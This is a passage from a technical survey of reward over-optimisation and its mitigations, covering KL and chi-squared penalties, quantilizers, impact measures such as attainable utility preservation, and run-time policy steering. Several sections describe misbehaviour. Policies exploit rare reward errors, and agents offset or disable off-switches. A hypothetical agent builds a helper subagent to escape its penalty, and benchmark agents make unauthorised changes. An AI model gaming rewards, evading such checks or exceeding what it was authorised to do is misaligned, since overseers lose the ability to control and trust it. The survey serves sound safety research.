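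They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-n, which draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n moves the policy by at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted the gold reward were

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

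where a and b are constants that differ between the two methods. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, an effect called over-optimisation. According to the formulas, best-of-n loses its entire gain at four times the KL of its peak, and reinforcement learning at e², or about 7.4, times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000, so its success there was a real prediction. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger policy started from a higher score but over-optimised by about the same amount.

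Most of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When they added one, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A heavier penalty made training settle sooner and at a smaller distance, much as stopping early would. But at any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, the penalty weight β only determines where on the gold reward curve training settles, and a designer without a gold reward has no direct way to tell where that curve peaks.

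They also found that KL is a poor way to compare training methods, since reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL than best-of-n. A policy can reach a large KL through changes that affect neither score, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted their results, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold reward. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

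More recent work asks how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), moving further cannot raise this ceiling and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the data therefore justifies only about log 2, or 0.7, extra nats.

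Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weak. Under either curve, extra data helps slowly. A 500-fold increase in comparisons raises √log M by only about 40%. The setting was also easier than real training, because they selected or reweighted answers sampled from the reference policy instead of training a new one, and used the gold reward to find the peak.

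The decline also occurs in ordinary training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. When they used the reward model alone, the score it gave kept rising, but results on external benchmarks eventually fell. Habits the reward model favoured spread to most responses and even to the models' reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score.

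Replacing the reference with the current policy from time to time can make a KL penalty more effective. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that such resets gave a better balance of gold reward and KL than a fixed β or one that shrank over time. However, repeated resets can let the policy drift far from the original reference. If each round reached its optimum, five rounds at β = 5 would lead to the same policy as one round at β = 1, which in the three-answer example gives the worthless answer 95% of the time. The reference would by then also be a policy that nobody has vetted.

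Some developers have dropped the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large-scale training for reasoning that works without it, including one system that uses rule-based rewards. The paper calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a faulty reward can do without correcting the reward. That fits what Gao and colleagues measured. Dropping the penalty is reasonable only where the rules capture what the designer wants.

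### Unlimited reward at almost no distance

A very large β keeps the policy close to the trusted one, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a small KL distance is no safeguard if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error grows.

Suppose the chance that a reward model overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t³. The reference policy then produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion answers. If a new policy raises the share of such answers to 1% and otherwise copies the reference, its average proxy reward rises by more than 10 points, and its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.15 nats. It could instead raise the share of answers with errors above a million, which the reference produces once in 10¹⁸ answers, to one in 100,000. The proxy reward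 again rises by more than 10 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. By favoring even larger errors, a policy can gain any amount of proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

The policy behaves like the reference almost all the time, so its true value barely changes. More exactly, if true value is light-tailed, the policy's true value ends up no higher than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart and show that it can occur in a language model whose reward depends only on the finished text.

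When errors are light-tailed, a policy can't get a large gain from rare, extreme errors while staying close to the trusted policy. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), the same 10-point gain would require close to 10 nats of divergence, however far into the tail the policy went. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true value has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. These conditions are demanding, and they acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of true value. The three-answer example has no heavy tail but still goes wrong, because the best possible answer is worth only 1 and the large error falls on a worthless answer.

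They tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would move the policy over 13 nats from the trusted one and add only about 0.02 to the average reward. This is reassuring about those two models, but the tests measured rewards instead of errors, and a stronger search or a different source of reward could reach worse cases.

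The theorem shows that bad policies exist close to the reference, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely both grow if β is fixed. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target. A policy with an already large proxy reward could then increase that reward further by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting its ordinary answers get worse.

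A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but the bound has to apply to each answer. If the designer limits only how much the average reward can add to the score, a policy can reach that limit through rare extreme errors and then reduce its KL divergence from the trusted policy towards zero.

### Penalising unusual states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) had proposed a different penalty a few months earlier in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from how a designer comes to trust a proxy. In a traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short journey times as long as people drive normally, so it looks like a good proxy. When the researchers trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the slip roads, which kept motorway traffic moving freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The correlation broke down once the policy reached situations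 that human drivers almost never create.

They therefore define a proxy by its correlation ρ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking means optimising the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference. Their main theorem puts a floor under the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of the ratio π/π₀ minus 1, whereas KL is the average of the ratio's logarithm. With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and χ² = 4, the true gain is at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1 standard deviation. With χ² = 16, the lower bound drops to −0.5, so the theorem no longer rules out a loss.

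Because χ² lacks the logarithm in KL divergence, it penalises a policy much more heavily for making rare events likely. At β = 1 in the three-answer example, the faulty answer is about 950 times as likely as under the reference, which adds about 6.5 to the KL divergence but about 900 to χ². In the heavy-tailed example, moving from errors above 1,000 to errors above a million cut the KL divergence about 500-fold, but it would raise χ² from 100,000 to 100 million. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), which studies over-optimisation in robot planners, credits Huang and colleagues with showing that χ² supports guarantees that KL cannot. However, Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem is expressed in standard deviations, so it gives no guarantee when the tail is so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite.

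They also apply the penalty to the states an agent reaches, whereas the usual KL penalty compares only its choice of action in each state. Their example is a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little, but over many doses it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The two penalties coincide for a chatbot that gives a single reply, because it has no later states to drift into, but they differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

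The researchers compared the penalties in the traffic and insulin simulations, a pandemic simulation, a language model experiment and a small grid world. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The last two columns show results for penalties on the combination of states and actions.

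| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, states and actions | χ², states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse, but the results support including states more clearly than they support χ². For insulin, almost all of the further improvement came from including states, and switching from KL to χ² added little. In the grid world, χ² made the larger difference. In the pandemic simulation, penalising states alone worked slightly better with KL than with χ². In the language model experiment, χ² scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, against 16.37 for the reference, but the KL runs varied by more than the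 difference between the two.

These results are also best cases, since Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at the weight that gave the highest true reward. The weight suggested by the theorem depends on ρ, which a designer who can't observe the true reward has to guess. A penalty on unusual states is also harder to compute than one on actions. An agent's action probabilities are available directly, but the researchers had to train a second network to estimate how unusual its states were. That estimate is itself a proxy, and a strong optimiser may find states that the network wrongly treats as familiar.

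### Quantilizers

A KL penalty limits only the average departure from the trusted policy, so an agent can still make a few rare answers far more likely. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer instead limits how much more likely any single action can become. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the design. The agent ranks actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a human might take. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top 10%.

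A q-quantilizer picks action a with probability at most π₀(a)/q, so if each action does an unknown but nonnegative amount of harm, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted policy π₀. If people cause a disaster once in a million actions, a 0.1-quantilizer based on their behavior causes one at most once in 100,000, no matter how wrong its score for the disaster is.

In the three-answer example, the top 10% consists of the faulty answer (0.1%) and the useful one (9.9%). A 0.1-quantilizer therefore gives the useful answer 99% of the time and the faulty one 1% of the time. No KL weight raised the useful answer's probability above 14%, because the KL optimum depends on the size of the mistaken score, whereas the quantilizer uses only the ranking. The example favors the quantilizer because the useful answer fills almost all of the top 10%. At q = 0.001, the quantilizer would give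 the faulty answer every time.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee when the costs are unknown. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the result. In the worst case, all of the hidden cost falls on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. An agent that multiplies one action's probability by 10 already risks 10 times the trusted policy's cost, so it may as well do the same for all the best-scoring actions.

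The optimality result assumes that whatever the score leaves out can't be very good. Carey proves that if the omitted part could be hugely valuable but only moderately harmful, either plain optimisation or plain imitation has a better guarantee. If its value and harm could both be unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

A limit on expected harm doesn't guarantee any benefit either. Sampling from the top fraction q amounts to conditioning on a score above some threshold, which Kwa and colleagues also analyse. If the score's error is independent of true value and has a much heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the expected true value falls back to the trusted policy's average.

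Carey's experiments gave mixed results. He trained quantilizers on recordings of people playing three simulated games, to copy the runs that scored best on a deliberately flawed measure. For a hopping robot, for example, the score rewarded leaning forward, so an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learner in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, when copying the top 1% of runs (q = 0.01), and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of those was a pinball game, the only case where the theoretical guarantee applied. The pinball data contained only 380 recorded games, so the top 1% was about four of them. Carey's abstract overstates these results by reporting that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

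Long tasks are also difficult, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the increases in probability multiply across actions. If a 0.1-quantilizer chooses each action separately, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to 10 billion times as likely as under the trusted policy. To limit the total increase to a factor of 10, the agent would have to sample each action from the top 79%, which is close to plain imitation. The agent can instead choose among complete plans, but then the designer needs a trusted distribution over them.

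### What the reference policy has to supply

All of these methods depend on a safe reference policy. If the reference does something harmful 1% of the time, a 0.01-quantilizer could do it up to 100% of the time, which is no limit. A KL or χ² penalty keeps the agent close to whatever the reference does, including its faults. In RLHF the reference is often the model from the previous stage of training, and training it to imitate human answers does not establish how rarely it fails. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy causes a disaster less than once in a million attempts takes about three million attempts without a disaster.

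The reference policy also has to be competent. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* points out that an image generator at the optimum of a KL penalty can't produce any image that its base model could never produce. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so almost any text remains possible, but making a rarer one likely requires moving further from the reference. Suppose the reference would find an excellent solution once in a billion attempts, and the designer wants the agent to find it half the time. The policy has to move at least 9.7 nats from the reference. A quantilizer would need q to be no more than two in a billion, and its guarantee would then allow 500 million times the reference policy's expected harm.

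## Penalties for side effects

If a designer has no trusted policy to compare the agent with, for instance because nobody has done the job before, they can compare outcomes instead of behaviour. They penalise the agent for changing the world more than its task requires, so they don't have to list the possible harms. A cleaning robot can break vases, spill paint or wedge a cupboard shut, and no list of such accidents would be complete, but all of them change the room.

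Some changes are part of the job. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast a robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room with one that breaks eggs for an omelette. Neither can undo the damage, but there is a way round the vase and no way to make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible change would rule out the omelette, so they use a weighted penalty. At each step the agent receives

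r − β d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has reached, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β is a scaling parameter that balances the penalty against the reward, as λ did in earlier formulas. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette. The designer still has to choose the measure and the baseline, and each choice can go wrong in its own way.

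### How to count change

The simplest measure of side effects is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. Its flaw is that the first irreversible act incurs the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more without further penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, counts the states that the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is the highest average value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is a discount factor. If γ = 1, R is simply the probability of ever getting there. The deviation is then

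d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where the sum runs over all states y and |S| is the number of states.

A room with one vase and ten places for a robot to stand has 20 states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all 20 (with γ = 1). Once it breaks, only the ten states with a broken vase remain reachable, so the deviation is 10/20 = 0.5. With a hundred vases, breaking one still rules out half of all arrangements and gives 0.5, while breaking all of them gives just under 1. The deviation is therefore larger for a hundred broken vases than for one, but each new breakage adds half as much as the one before, and the tenth adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which could correct this but would require asking people what they value. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which is feasible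 only in tiny worlds.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost and gained abilities instead. Their method is attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which describe goals the agent never has to pursue. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued only that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

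Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Scale(s) is the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), which keeps the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Say a robot has three auxiliary goals: looking at the vase, reaching the window and recharging. If it does nothing now, it could earn 8, 6 and 6 on them. If it walks through the vase, it could earn 0, 7 and 6, because the vase is broken and the window is nearer. The penalty is 8 + 1 + 0 = 9 and the scale is 20, so with λ = 0.67 the shortcut lowers the robot's reward by 0.67 × 9/20, or about 0.3.

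The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything the designer wants. Turner and colleagues argue that damage that hinders the designer's true goal usually hinders many others too. For example, a factory with a broken machine can't make any kind of widget. In their experiments, each auxiliary goal assigned a random reward to every state, and five such goals were enough to prevent side effects. They conclude that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to achieve others.

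That is plausible for broken machines, but less so for harms that don't affect the agent's own options, such as upsetting a stranger or polluting a distant river. Victoria Krakovna said on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. She mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of a bucket of water, whose importance depends on what people want to do with it. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) concludes that low impact is hard even to define, let alone build into a system.

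### What to compare the world with

The obvious baseline is the starting state, before the agent did anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent's only task is to reach a certain square, but it can knock the dish off the belt and so prevent an irreversible change, the customer eating the sushi. An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone, while agents using relative reachability or AUP's measure with this baseline knocked it off the belt. The penalty was meant to make the agents unobtrusive, but it gave them a reason to stop other people's ordinary activities, a problem researchers call interference.

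It is better to compare the actual world with how it would be now if the agent had never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly compare it with a world where nobody ever switched the AI on. The customer then eats the sushi in both worlds, so the agent is not penalized for the meal.

Penalizing deviations from a baseline causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a belt carries a vase towards the end, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent's best plan is to take the vase off, collect the reward and put it back on the belt to break. This is called offsetting. Similarly, a medical agent rewarded for curing a patient could then lower its penalty by letting the patient die.

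Whether the agent offsets depends on the measure as well as the baseline. It did not offset under undiscounted relative reachability, because it could always put the vase back on the belt. Rescuing the vase therefore put no state out of reach, so the agent had no penalty to offset. Offsetting returned with discounting, which also penalised states that merely took longer to reach.

Turner and colleagues introduced a third baseline, stepwise inaction, which the AUP formula above uses. It compares acting now with doing nothing now, given everything the agent has already done. The agent receives one penalty for lifting the vase off the belt, in the same step as the reward. It receives no penalty for standing still afterwards, so it has no reason to put the vase back.

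But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it falls, it would fall whether or not the agent acted at that step, so the penalty never counts the breakage. The remedy is to simulate two futures, one from the state after the action and one from the state after doing nothing, with the agent idle in both, and compare them. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones. Both methods require the agent to have a model of the world good enough to predict what would happen if it did nothing.

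Even a perfect model doesn't help if doing nothing is disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road with coffee in the car. If the agent stopped steering, the car would crash and the coffee would spill, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling the coffee while it drives. Following the road would be a better default than doing nothing, but they note that such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task.

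*Conservative Agency* tests these choices in five small gridworlds. The agent should avoid a different side effect in each: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The table shows where each version achieved the best possible outcome.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
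|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction throughout | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The last row makes relative reachability look worse than it is, because the version tested used inaction throughout as its baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass every test if it used their baseline and counted absolute changes. In a later version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues found that both measures worked well with stepwise inaction in their own tests on the sushi, the vase and a box-pushing task. However, they chose β for each test by checking the agent's true performance, which a designer usually can't do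 outside a simulation.

The off-switch column shows why AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent facing shutdown can do more for nearly every goal if it disables the switch. A penalty on losses alone does not apply to that gain, but a penalty on absolute change does, and it is large. The comparison must also cover enough future steps. Turner and colleagues give a case where the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Comparing one step at a time gives a penalty of 1, because an agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch at the next step. Comparing with shutdown gives 250 at their usual discount factor of 0.996. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

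*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes giving the agent a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable. The method is guaranteed to give the agent no incentive to interfere with events around it, but only in worlds without chance events. The paper leaves extending the guarantee to future work. The designer also has to choose which future tasks to include, and that choice determines what counts as a side effect.

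### Results in SafeLife

Worlds with a few dozen states are an easy test. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced SafeLife, a world with billions of states. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead and changes according to how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells. Nothing comes to life or dies in the eight squares around the agent, so it can ruin a moving pattern by walking past.

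Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents to add grey cells in marked areas or to remove red ones. The task reward ignored green cells. The side-effect score, which the agents never saw, measured how much the green cells' final positions differed from what they would have been without the agent.

Random rewards over billions of states would have taken far too long to learn, so the researchers used an auxiliary reward that was faster to learn. The agent first took random actions for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a neural network to compress each view of the grid into a single number. That number served as the only auxiliary reward, regardless of what it captured. The agent spent the next million steps learning how its actions affected this reward. In the remaining steps, it trained on the task with the AUP penalty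 while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares the result with agents trained by the same reinforcement learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's task reward | AUP's side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Add cells, easy version | higher | 28% of unpenalised |
| Add cells, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Add cells, with random sources of new cells | 111% of unpenalised | 39% |
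| Remove cells | about equal | about 75% |

It is surprising that an almost arbitrary number could protect the green cells, and more surprising that the penalised agents sometimes earned more. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also helped the agents learn the task. If so, the gain comes from imperfect training and would disappear for an agent that already had the best policy.

An agent with a cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects than one with AUP in the removal task and in the task with more green cells. It earned less reward, and usually earned none in the task where new cells kept appearing. In the other three tasks, the green cells don't change unless the agent disturbs them, so counting changes from the start nearly measures the side-effect score. The task with new cells is therefore the best evidence for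 AUP, because the cruder penalty failed there, while AUP cut side effects by more than half.

The sizes of these effects are less certain. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels. In a separate set of experiments on the easy task, AUP agents caused just over half the side effects of unpenalised agents, rather than 28%, and the results varied with the random choice of levels. Agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than agents with one, the opposite of what the gridworld results had suggested, and the researchers could not explain why. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agents more cautious, and at higher values they stopped moving.

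### Side effects of language-model agents

An agent that handles email can also cause harmful side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised, and a program compares this list with the changes the agent made. In a typical failure, the agent answered a customer's email as asked but also commented on a linked internal ticket without authorisation.

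Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Of the runs counted as successful, 12.8% included such a change. That figure is inflated by 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, where agents should have asked the user but the benchmark counted every run as successful. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. On the ambiguous tasks, agents acted without asking 38.8% of the time, even though they were instructed to ask.

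The benchmark lists every permitted change so that it doesn't have to list every harm. This works for a prepared office task, where few changes are permitted, but would be laborious for an open-ended job. The benchmark also measures side effects without training agents to avoid them. The closest thing to a remedy was an added instruction to seek confirmation, which cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models but lowered their completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

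Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the AUP penalty itself to language models. They replaced the auxiliary goals with overseers, which are smaller models that score each action an agent is considering. The penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

where q_i is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious default action. The agent takes the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is its own rating of the action. After each step, λ rises if the action was a violation and falls otherwise, much as a Lagrange multiplier does.

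The penalty was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical acts such as stealing and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, violations fell from 21.5% with no penalty to 12.7% with a target of 15%, while the average reward stayed about the same (54.0 and 55.5). A stricter target of 5% reduced violations to 6.2%, but the reward fell to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 earned by always choosing the safest option.

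This keeps AUP's formula but gives up its main attraction, because each overseer looks for a kind of wrongdoing that the researchers named in advance. Harms outside those five categories may go unnoticed. The default action also had to be the one with the fewest violations, so the method needs a way to detect violations before it can calculate the penalty. The experiment is good evidence that the weight can be tuned automatically, but it doesn't test whether preserving arbitrary abilities would protect anything in an office or a conversation.

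### Helpers that escape the penalty

AUP and relative reachability measure what the agent itself could still do. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the low-impact proposal, argued in 2020 that an agent could exploit this by building a subagent to do the work for it.

A hypothetical robot has the task of getting a blue button pressed, by any machine, and its only auxiliary goal is to press a red button. It builds a helper robot from nearby parts and programs it to leave the builder's chances unchanged if the builder heads for the red button, and otherwise to do whatever gets the blue button pressed. Under stepwise inaction, neither assembling the helper nor switching it on incurs a penalty, because no step changes how fast the builder could reach the red button compared with standing idle for that step. From then on the builder does nothing, which by definition incurs no penalty, while the helper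 can change the world to any extent.

Looking further ahead makes this harder. If the penalty compares simulated futures in which the builder stays idle, those futures include what the helper does in the meantime. The builder also stays idle in reality, so the helper can't behave well only in the simulation.

Another reply is to return to the baseline in which the agent never acted, so that the helper's later effects keep counting. Armstrong found that this works for penalties on lost ability, such as relative reachability. The builder can still make a helper, but the two together must preserve whatever the builder could originally do. The baseline works much less well for penalties on gained ability. A helper that takes no orders can stand next to the red button without increasing the builder's ability to press it, so a rule against gaining the power to press the button becomes a weaker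 rule against the helper actually pressing it. AUP penalises both losses and gains, so a helper would have to keep the builder's abilities near their original level, and Armstrong judged that it could mostly do so. This baseline also brings back offsetting, so a designer who adopts it to stop helpers has to deal with the vase on the belt again.

Counting the helper's abilities as the agent's own seems a natural solution, but it requires a way to recognise a helper. Armstrong compares a robot programmed to roll past the red button with a boulder that happens to roll past it. Neither can stop and press the button, the robot because of its program and the boulder because of its momentum, and it is unclear why a penalty should treat them differently.

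Adding auxiliary goals gives the helper more conditions to satisfy at once. That should stop a simple helper, but a capable one has more ways to satisfy them. *Appendix*, a supplement on how a subagent could become powerful, points out that a capable helper could keep the builder's prospects at whatever level makes the penalty small. For example, the helper might stand ready to change those prospects if the builder asked. The builder never asks, but being able to ask is enough to change the penalty.

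The SafeLife agents had no way to build anything of this kind, so their results are not evidence for or against the objection. But an agent with access to a computer may be able to write a program and leave it running.

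## Guidance applied while the agent is acting

A designer may have to work with an agent that is already trained. Retraining it with a penalty can be slow and expensive, and the designer may want different conduct next month. The alternative is to blend in a second policy at run time, as in the earlier cyber-defence example:

π(a) = (1 − α) π_task(a) + α π_align(a)

Here π_task(a) is the probability that the trained policy gives to action a, π_align(a) is the probability under a policy that favours good conduct, and α is the weight given to the second policy.

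### From scores to a policy

The alignment policy usually starts as a set of scores. Suppose an agent can tell the truth, stay silent or lie, and a classifier that detects deception scores these options −3, 0 and 2. To discourage deception, the designer reverses the signs, which gives 3, 0 and −2. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities of 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. If the task policy would lie 80% of the time, an agent that mixes the two policies equally (α = 0.5) lies about 40% of the time.

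Mixing is equivalent to choosing a policy at random at every step. The alignment policy picks the action with probability α, and the task policy picks it otherwise. This gives weak protection over a long run. If the task policy would lie at each of ten opportunities and the alignment policy never would, an agent with α = 0.8 has only an 11% chance of getting through all ten without lying. Mixing can also fail when each policy is safe on its own. Suppose one policy steers left round a tree, the other steers right, and getting past takes two steps in the same direction. An equal mix hits the tree half the time.

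Unlike α, the weight λ on a training penalty changes what the agent learns, so the agent can look for a new plan that earns nearly as much reward without the misconduct. With α, the agent keeps its old plan and faces interruptions it never learned to work around. However, the designer can change α at any time, and the task policy has had no chance to learn how to exploit the alignment scores.

Unlike λ, α has no units, but the units of reward can still affect the agent's choices. If the task policy comes from estimates of future reward, softmax has to turn those into probabilities too. Two actions worth 10 and 9 points get probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the designer records the same rewards in units ten times larger, as 1.0 and 0.9, the probabilities become about 52% and 48%. An agent that always took the better action before softmax was applied would then choose almost at random, even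 at α = 0.

### Steering agents in text games

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of mixing on MACHIAVELLI, the set of labelled text adventures. They chose ten of its 134 games and trained a reinforcement learner on each to maximise points. They also trained a classifier for each kind of conduct, such as killing, stealing or deception, using different games. Each steered agent then avoided one kind of conduct at a time.

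The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and violations on a scale where an agent choosing at random scores 100. For steered agents, the deception and killing columns each show results from agents that targeted that kind of conduct, while the total is an average over agents with different targets. The "artificial conscience" is a penalty during training that lowers an action's estimated value when a classifier rates the action as harmful.

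| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 29.7 | 162 | 142 | 162 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 79 | 101 |
| Steered, α = 1.0 | 11.9 | 95 | 65 | 50 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 98 | 102 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The researchers counted violations from the benchmark's own labels, so an agent could not get a good result just by exploiting errors in the classifiers. Full steering halved killing relative to the artificial conscience, which supports their conclusion that steering outperforms the training-time method, but only if the aim is to suppress one kind of conduct regardless of the points lost. Steering offered a much worse trade-off between points and violations. The artificial conscience kept 93% of the unsteered agent's points, while an equal mix kept 53% and lowered the violation total by only about 6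 more. Full steering earned no more points than random play.

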